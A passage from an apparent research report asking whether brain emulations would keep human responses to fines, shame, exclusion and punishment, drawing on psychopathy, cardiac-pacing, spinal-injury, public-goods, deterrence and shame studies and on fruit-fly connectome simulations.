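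The equal performance should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers chose an easy version of the task to produce it. If one group had made many more errors, differences between the scans would have partly reflected those errors. Other studies have found that men with psychopathy do worse when the rule changes. One that Gregory and colleagues cite, *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (De Brito, Viding and colleagues, 2013), gave this kind of test to 17 violent offenders with psychopathy, 28 without it and 21 non-offenders. The easy version gives feedback more often and more consistently, so perhaps these men learn adequately from immediate, reliable penalties but badly from the slow, uncertain ones that courts impose. This is a guess based on 12 men playing for points, but it is worth testing because a society of emulations could probably impose penalties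 faster than human courts can.

Threats may influence people with strong psychopathic tendencies less than losses do. A sign that something unpleasant is near normally makes people hold back, even from unrelated actions. Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, found that this automatic response is weaker in violent offenders with stronger psychopathic tendencies. Such an offender might learn from paying a fine but respond little to a warning notice.

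An accurate emulation of one of these men would presumably share his unusual response to punishment, and the problem would not be limited to copies of criminals. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* compared 19 violent offenders with 19 matched controls and also scanned 100 people from the general population who had no convictions. The offenders with psychopathy had less dense grey matter in the orbitofrontal cortex and anterior insula. Among the 100, those who scored higher on the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as callousness, had less dense grey matter in the same regions. Someone chosen as a template for an excellent career could also have these traits to some degree.

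Gregory and colleagues' scans also suggest that an emulation's sensitivity to punishment is better tested by comparing its neural activity with the template's and observing what it does after a penalty. Builders could record every simulated neuron and might check only whether the right regions became active after the penalty, but the men with psychopathy would have scored highest on that test.

### A rare deletion and a life without panic

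The responses can also change without any structural brain damage that a doctor would notice. Jo Cameron, from Scotland, needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation at 66 that most patients find very painful. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) describe her case, without naming her, in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*. She had a lifelong history of painless cuts and burns, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. She scored zero on a standard anxiety questionnaire and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. The researchers found her talkative, happy and optimistic, though she had long been forgetful about words and keys.

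They traced this to two genetic changes in and near FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide and several other fatty chemicals. Anandamide acts on the same receptors as cannabis and affects pain, anxiety and the unlearning of fear. Cameron had inherited a common variant that makes the enzyme less active and a rare deletion close to the gene. Her blood anandamide level was 70% higher than in four comparison subjects, and her levels of two related chemicals were about three times as high.

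Evidence from her family gives this explanation some support. Her son has the deletion but not the common variant, and is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter lack the deletion and feel pain normally. Habib and colleagues did not know how the deletion affected the enzyme when they published the case. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues later investigated this in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023).

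The evidence about Cameron's anxiety is thinner than the evidence about her pain. She completed a questionnaire and gave her own account, but plenty of people score low on anxiety questionnaires. Habib and colleagues didn't ask how she reacts to disapproval or the prospect of a fine, as they had no reason to, so her case can't settle whether sanctions would affect her less. Her son's anxiety would also be relevant, but the report on the family is about pain.

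Still, the case illustrates what a wiring diagram would miss. Suppose an engineer copied an anxious man's wiring perfectly but set the breakdown of anandamide too low. If the chemistry works as Habib and colleagues think, the emulation could be calmer than he ever was, and it would probably make a good impression. Other chemicals may matter in similar ways. In *Oxytocin normalizes the implicit processing of fearful faces in psychopathy*, a dose of oxytocin changed how men with psychopathy processed frightened faces. This also hints that an emulation's owner might easily adjust such a response on purpose.

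### Pacing the heart in mice

The cases so far involve something missing from the brain or its chemistry. An emulation would also lack a biological heart, and psychologists have argued since the 1880s about how much emotion depends on the body. William James proposed that people feel afraid because they notice themselves trembling, not the other way around. If he was right, a copied brain that received no signals from a body would feel little emotion.

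This is difficult to test because fear speeds up the heart, so the two usually occur together. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, separated them in mice. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle, and fitted each mouse with a small vest that held a light over its chest. Flashes through the skin drove the heart at 900 beats per minute in half-second bursts, with a second and a half between them, while the mice moved about freely.

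A racing heart alone did not bother the mice, which spent as much time in a chamber where the pacing was on as in one where it was off. But in a raised maze with open and walled arms, the paced mice avoided the open arms more than other mice did. Pacing at 660 beats per minute, within the normal range for a mouse, had no such effect.

The experiment that most resembled deterrence used thirsty mice that had learned to press a lever for water. With no risk of punishment, the paced mice pressed as often as the others. Then the researchers made 10% of presses deliver a mild electric shock to the feet instead of water. The paced mice pressed less and waited longer after each shock, and three of the eight gave up before the end of the session. The unpaced mice cut back only when the researchers raised the risk to 30%.

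In the deterrence model, *p* × *c* > *b*, both groups faced the same *p*, a 10% chance of a shock, and the same *b*, the value of the water. In a separate hot-plate test, pacing did not make the mice more sensitive to pain. The fast heartbeat apparently made the mice give the same risk more weight. If people work in a similar way, an emulation whose simulated heart was too steady might need a higher chance of punishment than its template did to be deterred.

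Hsueh and colleagues then investigated how the heart affected behaviour. Pacing increased activity in the posterior insula, which receives signals from inside the body. When the researchers silenced this region with another light, all the paced mice finished the lever task despite the shocks. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex made no difference. *Cardiac optogenetics*, a short commentary by researchers who were not involved in the study (Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote, 2023), describes the insula as mediating the apprehension caused by pacing.

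In a control experiment on mice without pacing, silencing the insula did not make them bolder in the maze or more willing to press the lever when 30% of presses brought a shock. So the ordinary fear of a shock did not depend on this route. The heart seems to amplify a fear that the brain can produce without it, at least over a half-hour session. The groups were small (eight mice each in the main lever experiment), and a mouse that stops pressing a lever is very different from an accountant who decides not to falsify an invoice.

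### Emotion after spinal cord injury

Spinal cord injury blocks many of the signals between the body and the brain, and higher injuries block more of them. In interviews for *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) asked 26 injured men to compare their feelings before and after the injury. They reported less fear, anger and sexual excitement, but more sentimentality, meaning that they cried easily at moving events. On average, the changes were greater in men with higher injuries. Apart from the increase in sentimentality, this is roughly what James's theory would predict.

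Hohmann was paraplegic and knew all the men well. That probably made them franker with him, but he also had a personal history with the question and perhaps expectations about the answer. The men were comparing the present with memories of life before their injuries. A man who rarely gets into fights any more might report less anger because he has less to be angry about.

Later patients who made the same kind of comparison reported the opposite, that they had become more emotionally excitable overall since their injury. By 2010, many studies had found no general loss of emotion. Deady, North and colleagues (2010) remark in *Examining the effect of spinal cord injury on emotional awareness* that the belief in such a loss persists despite these studies.

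Studies that measure the body directly also give mixed results. In one comparison, people with quadriplegia looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Their skin showed no sweat response, but their brains' electrical response was similar to that of able-bodied people. They rated the unpleasant pictures as somewhat less unpleasant, but so did a group of athletes, so the ratings are not clear support for James.

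Another disorder, pure autonomic failure, removes the automatic changes in heart rate, blood pressure and sweating but leaves movement intact. Heims, Critchley and colleagues tested patients with the disorder in 2004 and concluded that social and motivational functioning does not critically depend on feedback from these bodily responses. *Pure Autonomic Failure*, in the web notes to the book *How Emotions Are Made*, cites their paper and adds that spinal injury reduces the intensity of feeling very little. Notes for a Le Moyne College psychology course instead present the disorder as evidence that emotional feelings need bodily arousal, although they present paralysis as evidence against this.

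On balance, the evidence from patients suggests that the body plays a modest role in emotion. Losing much of the body's feedback may weaken some emotions in some people, but it does not seem to abolish fear or make people indifferent to one another.

### Whether a copy would need a body

Some critics of brain emulation think love and fear depend on a living body, so a copied brain without one would soon lose both. The usual reply is that people who have been paralysed since birth love their families, so a perfect copy of such a person's brain, with similar inputs and outputs, should love them too.

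Evidence from patients with spinal cord injuries counts against the view that emotion needs working limbs, but it gives weaker support for leaving out the body altogether. A person with a severed spinal cord still has a heart, lungs and glands that send signals to the brain. The vagus nerve runs from the chest and abdomen to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones travel in the blood. Most people with quadriplegia can also feel their own faces blush. Pure autonomic failure removes a different set of signals but also leaves many others. No patient has ever lived without any of these signals, so we can't tell from these cases what a brain with no bodily input would feel, or whether it would work at all.

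A simulated body could be enough for an emulation to inherit bodily fear responses. If the posterior insula reacts to a racing heart, a simulated heart could send it the same pattern of signals. The simulation would have to be precise, because carbon dioxide studies indicate that the strength of a bodily signal matters as well as its presence. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, healthy volunteers took two breaths of air containing different amounts of the gas, and their fear and discomfort rose with the dose. An emulation whose simulated blood chemistry was slightly wrong might feel mild alarm permanently, or never feel alarm when it should. Whoever ran the simulated body could also alter the emulation's fears without changing its emulated brain.

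The insula is a reason to take the body model seriously even if shame is the only response of interest, because brain regions that monitor the body also take part in reactions to other people. PsyPost's *Loss of empathy in frontotemporal dementia traced to weakened brain signals* describes an experiment in which 28 patients and 28 healthy people saw pictures of needles pricking someone's hand. In the healthy people, the pictures activated the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the thalamus, which also process pain and other signals from the person's own body.

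The critics also argue that a digital copy may need other people's care less than a human does, because it can switch to another body and is hard to kill. Its emotions might therefore fade even if its brain and body signals were perfect. The example of paralysis can't settle this, because people with paralysis are as mortal as anyone else and many rely on others more than most people do.

### Comparing a copy with its template

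Scanning would destroy the template's brain, so any comparison between her and the emulation would have to start while she was alive. The patient studies suggest three tests. She could watch a video of herself singing, wait for an unpleasant event that she knew was coming, and play a game in which the penalties changed without warning. The emulation would later do the same, and its builders would compare its pulse, brain activity and choices with hers.

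Comparing an emulation with an average person would be much less informative than comparing it with the person it was copied from. Of the 12 people with intact amygdalas who breathed carbon dioxide, 9 did not panic, and nobody would call their brains faulty. An emulation that stayed calm might be a bad copy of a nervous person or a good copy of a calm one. Even the original person might react differently from one day to the next, so she would have to take each test several times.

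Suppose she squirmed at the video every time, but her emulation's simulated pulse stays steady when it watches. The fault could be in the brain model, which no longer produces the command to speed up the heart, or in the body model, which doesn't respond to it. Engineers could look for the command in the simulated nerves that lead to the heart. If they find it, the body model needs repair. Otherwise, the emulation may have lost the ability to feel embarrassed, though it will probably still say, sincerely, that it found the video mortifying.

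## Experiments on how people respond to sanctions

Experiments on people can measure how much cheating or violence a response to sanctions prevents. They also help identify what triggers the response, which an emulation's surroundings would have to supply. Comparing an emulation with the person it was copied from could show whether the response survived copying, but not how much cheating or violence it prevents.

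### Fines in a cooperation game

Economists often study punishment with a public goods game. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran one with 1,120 university students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. Four anonymous players at computers each received 20 tokens, worth real money, and chose how many to keep and how many to invest in a group project. The project paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token invested. If all four invested everything, each earned 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. A player who kept everything while the others invested everything earned 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, so free-riding earned 12 extra tokens.

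Groups played ten rounds without fines and ten with them. In the rounds with fines, players saw what each member had invested and could then pay to fine one another. Each token a player spent on a fine took three from the person fined. Nobody learned who had fined them.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had developed this design. In the last round of one of their early experiments, more than half of the players invested nothing when fines were impossible. When fines were possible and groups stayed together, 82.5% invested everything. If groups stay together, players might fine a free-rider in the hope of better treatment later, so for a study published in 2002 Fehr and Gächter regrouped players after every round. People still paid to fine free-riders, apparently out of anger, and cooperation remained high.

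The deterrence model, *p* × *c* > *b*, fits the results from Boston well. Players there spent an average of 2.74 tokens to fine a member who had invested at least 11 tokens less than they had. Three such players would take about 25 tokens from a free-rider (3 × 2.74 × 3), roughly twice what free-riding earned.

In other cities, the option of fining people raised investment much less. The table gives the average investment, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the 16 cities.

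| City | Without fines | With fines | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Fines raised investment in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to antisocial punishment, their term for fining someone who invested as much as the punisher or more. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat and Athens. Revenge is a likely motive, because players who had just received fines were more likely to punish generous members in the next round. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law is weak and people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging.

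The cities differed much less in how harshly players fined free-riders. In all but one city, low investors who were fined invested more in the next round, although the increase was statistically significant in only 11. The increase was smaller where players also fined generous members. Perhaps players saw little point in investing more if they could be fined for that too, or perhaps people in some cities feel less ashamed of being fined.

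The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for emulations. If the first is right, an emulation of a student from Athens who joined a group of Bostonians would probably soon invest as much as they did. If the second is right, the emulation would keep its lower sensitivity.

Players in this game respond to fines that their peers impose after seeing what they did. The players were anonymous, so none could lose a friend or a job over their behavior, and the game therefore leaves out most of the harm a bad reputation does.

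### Certainty and severity outside the laboratory

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews evidence from real crime and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. This evidence suggests a flaw in the deterrence model, in which doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity.

Several of the studies he finds most convincing tested whether harsher penalties reduce crime. In California, a third conviction for certain serious crimes could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had been tried for a second such crime but convicted of a lesser one. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, penalties rise sharply at 18, when offenders move from juvenile to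 adult courts, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. In a national survey, young men's estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they came of age, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

The evidence on the certainty of punishment is more consistent. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on whether police are visible, changed less. In a randomised experiment, researchers roughly doubled police patrols at some high-crime locations and left patrols unchanged at others. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Seven of nine evaluations of this kind of policing found significant reductions, and the crime did not simply move to nearby areas.

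Nagin thinks police deter people mostly by standing where a crime might otherwise happen, and much less by catching offenders afterwards. If so, people are responding to a visible risk at the moment of temptation. He also describes a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of jail persuaded people to pay overdue fines, even though the jail term would have been short. A modest penalty can therefore be enough if people expect it.

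Other reviews broadly agree. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) calls the evidence for deterrence mixed overall, but finds considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), a review by the research company NSI, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. The ranking of speed is the least certain, because speed is hard to measure and, as Nagin notes, has been studied much less. Some people would also rather get a prison term over with than wait for it.

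One explanation for the power of certainty is that an arrest is costly in itself. Family and friends disapprove, and an employer may dismiss the person, whatever the court decides. Suppose these informal costs are as bad as losing 300. Half of arrests lead to a prison term as bad as losing 400, and the chance of arrest is 5%. The expected cost of the crime is then

0.05 × (300 + 0.5 × 400) = 25.

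Doubling the chance of arrest raises the expected penalty from 25 to 50, while making the prison term twice as bad raises it only to 0.05 × (300 + 0.5 × 800) = 35. But if the arrest doesn't bother anyone the offender cares about, the 300 for the arrest itself falls to zero. The expected penalty then starts at 10, and doubling either the chance of arrest or the badness of prison raises it to 20.

If this explanation is right, certainty would keep its advantage among emulations only if they had reputations to lose. Alternatively, the later years of a long sentence may add little deterrence because people contemplating a robbery hardly think about them. An emulation that kept its template's habits of thought would presumably also give those years little thought, whether or not it had a reputation to lose.

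Fearing a penalty and learning from one are also separate effects in this evidence. Nagin and his co-authors found that prison, compared with punishments such as probation, either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it. The players in the cooperation game usually behaved better after a fine, but they could put things right within minutes and did not get a criminal record. A government that imprisoned emulations so that they would learn from it would be relying on an effect that researchers have not found in people.

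### Shame and the opinion of an audience

Informal sanctions deter people only if they care what others think of them. *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame* (Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues, 2018) tested how closely shame follows other people's opinions. The researchers recruited 899 people in 15 small communities, including herders in Mongolia, farmers in Nepal and fishers in Mauritius, and described 12 acts or traits to them, such as stealing from the community, being lazy or being ugly. One group rated how negatively they would view someone who fit each description, and the other rated how much shame they would feel if it applied to them.

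For each community, the researchers averaged each set of ratings by act or trait, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. The correlation averaged 0.84 across communities and ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. Different people supplied the two sets, so nobody could have produced the match by trying to be consistent. Shame in one community also matched the opinions of people in the other 14, though less closely (average correlation 0.69). Communities that were near each other or had similar languages or religions did not agree more than the rest.

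Sznycer and colleagues take the match as evidence that shame evolved to protect people's standing with others. *The evolution of shame and its display* explains that, on this theory, the shame people feel in advance also depends on the odds of discovery. Shame would then follow roughly the same calculation as the deterrence model, with lost esteem as the penalty.

The correlations have held up in later work. *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?* (Cohen, Chun and Sznycer, 2020) repeated an earlier version of the study with students in Hawaii, and the results met all three criteria for success that the researchers had set beforehand. A high correlation is easier to get when the examples range from trivial to terrible, so *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* (Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer, 2023) tested Americans and Indians on events that were similarly disgraceful,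 and concluded that shame is precise.

However, all these participants rated imagined events, and nobody had to give anything up. The correlations also don't show whether expecting others to think badly of them causes people's shame. People might instead agree about which acts are wrong and feel ashamed of those acts.

Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues (2018), in *The true trigger of shame*, tested whether people feel shame when others might think badly of them, even if they have done nothing wrong. In one story in their first study, 277 American adults imagined being a waiter who puts a $50 note into a shared tip box and takes out $50 in change. In one version, nobody else is there. In another, two colleagues walk in as the waiter takes the money out, but they are looking for a lost phone and may not notice. In a third, they stare straight at the waiter. The act is innocent each time, yet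 participants expected to feel more ashamed when the distracted colleagues were present than when nobody was (an effect size of *r* = 0.23). They expected slightly more shame when the colleagues stared, though that further increase was only marginally significant.

In the second study, 57 female students met face to face in groups, then played a public goods game in separate cubicles. Afterwards, the researchers told some of them by computer that nobody in the group wanted to continue with them, and showed them comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help." They told the others that everybody wanted to continue with them. The researchers had made up these verdicts and assigned them almost entirely at random. Students who were rejected felt more ashamed (*r* = 0.37), while the amount they had contributed made almost no difference (*r* = 0.03). Rejection had a similar effect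 among the 25 students who had contributed everything they had (*r* = 0.33), but this estimate is quite uncertain because the group was so small.

Robertson and colleagues conclude that being devalued is enough to make people ashamed, even if they have done nothing wrong. The stories support this well, since only the audience changed. The experiment with real groups is weaker evidence because it compared rejection and an accusation of meanness with acceptance and compliments, so some of the difference may come from the compliments. Each study also measured the feeling of shame with a single question.

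An institution that relied on shame would need accurate information as well as susceptible members. A false accusation could hurt an innocent emulation as much as a true accusation would hurt a guilty one, and a guilty emulation that nobody suspected might feel little shame.

In a field experiment published in 2008, the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested whether people were more likely to vote when others might disapprove of them for not voting. Before a primary election in Michigan, they sent letters to about 80,000 randomly chosen households. Turnout was 29.7% among people who received no letter and 31.5% among those whose letter only urged them to do their civic duty. It was 34.5% when the letter also listed who in the household had voted in past elections, and 37.8% when the letter listed the neighbours' records too and promised to send everyone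 an updated list after the election.

The last increase, of 3.3 percentage points, is the best measure of what an audience of neighbours added, although it may include some people who voted because they learned that their neighbours had. But the experiment measured voting in a real election, and the only penalty for not voting was that neighbours would know.

### Exclusion by people and by software

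Psychologists study exclusion with a computer game called Cyberball, in which a participant and two other players, usually cartoon figures, throw a ball to one another. After a few throws, the other two stop throwing to the participant. Nobody accuses the participant of anything, so the game comes closer to isolating exclusion than Robertson and colleagues' experiment does.

In a 2004 study, Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson told some participants in a game that the other players were people, and told others that a computer controlled those players. Being excluded from the game lowered both groups' self-esteem and their sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence by about the same amount. In a second experiment, the effects were similar whether participants believed the other players had chosen to ignore them or were following a script.

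A 2015 meta-analysis by Chris Hartgerink and colleagues combined 120 Cyberball studies with nearly 12,000 participants. On average, excluded participants reported feeling worse than included ones by more than 1.4 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical excluded participant felt worse than about nine in ten of those who kept getting the ball.

Cyberball's effect is one of the largest in social psychology, but it is an effect on how people say they feel a few minutes after the game. A person hurt by exclusion may try to win the group back, leave, or retaliate. Robertson and colleagues point out that people who lose others' esteem without doing anything wrong may respond with anger and aggression as well as shame. Cyberball is therefore strong evidence that exclusion hurts, but much weaker evidence that threatening to exclude people makes them follow rules.

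The result with computers is the most useful one for emulations because it suggests that the response does not depend on believing that someone disapproves. An emulation of a person might feel excluded when scheduling software kept leaving it out of meetings, even if it knew the software had no opinion of it.

### Changing compliance with an electric current

*Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation* (Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr, 2013) tested the effect of altering brain activity, rather than a person's situation as in the experiments above. The 63 participants received either a weak current through the scalp or a sham version. The current was meant to make neurons in the right lateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, more or less excitable. Each participant then divided money with an anonymous partner. In some rounds the partner had to accept the division,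 and in others the partner could punish a stingy one.

When the current made the region more excitable, participants shared more under the threat of punishment but less when there was no threat. Making it less excitable had the opposite effects. The current affected compliance most strongly when the threat came from another person.

*Our sense of fairness changes with weak electric stimulation* (Bownds, 2013), a science blog post, quotes the finding that the current did not change what participants thought was fair or what punishment they expected. This is the detail that matters most for emulations. In a University of Zurich press release carried by Medical Xpress, *Brain stimulation affects compliance with social norms* (2013), Fehr drew the lesson for the law that people who can tell right from wrong may still lack the ability to comply.

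The electrical current changed participants' choices even though they could gain the same amount from an unfair division and expected the same punishment for it. The deterrence model has no variable for this change because it assumes that the brain will turn those expectations into restraint.

Engineers would have to set how easily an emulation's neurons fire. If they set this slightly wrong in this region, the copy might know the rule, predict the penalty correctly and still break the rule more often than the person it was copied from. The patients with dementia had lost large amounts of tissue, whereas these participants were healthy and the change in how easily their neurons fired was small and temporary. Participants were also randomly assigned to each type of current, so the results are much better evidence of a cause than those from the patients.

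In BrainFacts's *Neural Circuits of Fair Play Discovered in the Human Brain*, Christian Ruff says the region probably coordinates a whole network. If so, a good copy of this area alone would not be enough to reproduce a person's response to sanctions. Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Can Control Compliance with Social Norms* reports that the region is not fully developed in teenagers. An emulation of someone at 16 might therefore respond to threats differently than an emulation of the same person at 40, even if both copies were perfect.

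Later studies complicate the result for voluntary compliance. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Altered Voluntary Cooperative Norms Compliance*, making the region more excitable increased voluntary compliance, the opposite of what Ruff and colleagues had found in a different game. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Right Lateral Prefrontal Cortex* reports that when people cooperated voluntarily, the current changed their beliefs about what they ought to do. Gross, Emmerling and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, object that the earlier studies had to infer people's norms and selfish impulses from their behaviour, and could not distinguish following a norm from being generous. They gave their own participants an explicit rule that sometimes required them to favour themselves.

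These problems make it hard to say what the region does when there is no threat of punishment. They cast less doubt on the finding that the current changed compliance under threat, although that finding comes from a single experiment with 63 people and still needs to be replicated.

### Triggers that would remain in a virtual setting

It would be easy to give emulations an audience. Participants in the shame studies felt ashamed when they read a description, and the Michigan voters responded to a letter, so neither a body nor a physical crowd is necessary. Emulations would need colleagues who could find out what they had done and whose opinion mattered to them. The waiter in the story has to work with the same people the next day. An emulation that would never meet its colleagues again might mind their stares less, but none of these experiments tested that.

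*Exclusion* would be just as available as a sanction against emulations. Cyberball already takes place in a very crude virtual setting, but participants play it only once, for a few minutes. An emulation that dealt every day with software that ignored it might get used to this, as people get used to automated telephone menus, and still be hurt when its friends ignored it.

A *credible penalty* requires the emulation to have something to lose and to expect to lose it. Fines would meet the first requirement if emulations earned and spent money. Visible monitoring might meet the second by raising the apparent chance of being caught, as a police patrol does. It is unknown whether a monitoring notice would deter an emulation as much as a police officer would. The field studies tested officers on the street, and a template's fear of them may depend partly on their physical presence. Copying an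 emulation would also change who suffers a penalty and when.

### Differences between human groups

Findings from one group may not hold for another, even when both are biological humans. A researcher who knew only the Boston results would expect fines to raise investment in Muscat from 10.0 tokens to 18.7, but investment with fines was actually 9.9. Reweighting by age or social class would do little to correct this error, because Herrmann and colleagues had deliberately recruited similar students everywhere. The researcher would need to know how people in Muscat use fines, which the Boston data don't show.

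Shame varies less between cultures. The opinions of a person's own community accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in shame between the 12 acts and traits, and the opinions of distant communities accounted for 48%. But Sznycer and colleagues chose acts and traits that they expected people everywhere to judge, and they acknowledge that the match between communities would be weaker for local taboos. Cultures may also differ in how much they rely on shame. *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride*, a review of research on these emotions, cites studies suggesting that collectivist cultures place more emphasis on shame and individualist cultures place more on guilt.

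The basic responses to sanctions therefore seem to vary less between societies than the effects of any particular institution do. Almost everyone dislikes being fined or scorned by neighbours, but whether fines produce cooperation depends on who imposes them and for what. A lawmaker could reasonably expect emulations of Bostonians to resent free-riders and to feel ashamed when others caught them cheating. The lawmaker could expect fines to nearly double their cooperation, as happened in Boston, only if the emulations also went on punishing one another as Bostonians do. They might not if most of their neighbours were copies of people from Athens, or if they had lived for years under courts that none of them trusted.

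## Emulations of animal brains built so far

The experiments on fines, arrests and exclusion all used living people, and nobody can run them on an emulation yet. The nearest substitutes are computer models of fruit-fly brains. Real flies refuse bitter food and learn to avoid smells that came with an electric shock, so researchers can check whether a model fly reacts to something unpleasant and whether it behaves differently afterwards.

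### From a wiring diagram to a running model

Researchers store a connectome as a table with a row and a column for every neuron. Each entry is the number of synapses from one neuron to another, with a minus sign if the sending neuron inhibits its targets. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used such a table to simulate 127,400 neurons from an adult fly.

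They used one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron that still produces spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added up, and fires a spike if the total reaches a threshold. Let *u* be the neuron's voltage above its resting level, in millivolts, and *g* the input still acting on it. With time in milliseconds,

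20 × d*u*/d*t* = *g* − *u* and 5 × d*g*/d*t* = −*g*.

The first equation pulls the voltage towards *g*, and the second makes *g* fade within a few milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it changes *g* in each of its targets 1.8 milliseconds later by

0.275 × (number of synapses),

upwards if the neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. A target fires when its *u* reaches 7. It then returns to rest and ignores all input for 2.2 milliseconds.

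A spike that arrives through 100 synapses adds 27.5 to *g*, which raises the target neuron's voltage by at most 4.3 millivolts, too little to make it fire from rest. Two such spikes arriving together could raise the voltage by 8.7 millivolts, so the target fires unless an inhibitory neuron connected to it by another 100 synapses fires at the same moment.

Every neuron in Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain has the same firing threshold and leaks charge at the same rate. They took these values from earlier work on flies and fitted only the voltage change per synapse, 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made one motor neuron, which helps extend the fly's mouthpart, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

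Despite so little fitting, the model was right about 91% of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check in living flies. Some of these were easy to get right. In one test, the researchers stimulated 106 types of neuron and watched whether the mouthpart extended. The model was right about 101 of them, but always predicting no movement would have been right for about 92. Without this test, accuracy was 84%. The real wiring mattered, since sugar activated the motor neuron in every run with the true connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones.

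When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's bitter-sensing neurons along with its sugar-sensing ones, the motor neuron fired less, just as real flies stop extending their mouthparts when they taste something bitter. This aversion came from the copied wiring and was not programmed separately, which slightly supports the inheritance claim. But the result depends on the assumption that neurons releasing glutamate are inhibitory. When the researchers treated them as excitatory instead, the effect of bitterness disappeared.

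### A fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that the company had copied a fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" and said its behaviour was 91% accurate. The 91% figure matches the share of correct predictions in Shiu and colleagues' study of a simulated brain without a body. It does not measure how closely the behaviour of a fly with a virtual body matches that of a living fly.

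Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the system. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar or dust, stimulate the matching sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the body's 87 joints to carry out these instructions. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

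The engineers acknowledged that they had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, and they described the visual input as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affected behaviour. Hunger, hormones, plasticity and learning were largely missing. Andregg had also acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories.

The trained controllers make it hard to know how much the copied brain contributes. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained a network to translate between them. The body walked plausibly, although worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network connected in the same way might also produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering,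 conceded that his company's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The same problem would arise with punishment. If a trained controller made a simulated fly retreat after every shock, viewers would think the fly disliked being shocked, whatever was happening in its brain.

### The male fly and the viral demonstrations

In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a larger map, showing the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that it contains 166,700 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count 125 million synaptic connections and call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Commands to the legs pass through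 the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, so a model that includes it needs less guesswork about how the brain moves the body.

People soon posted videos of the fly's brain playing video games, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Some viewers worried that it was being tortured. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind the videos and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the projects whose code he found did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the video in which a fly plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said that the system had been overtrained on one song and could not play others. In other projects, developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself until it did what they wanted, so the fly's own wiring did not explain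 the behavior.

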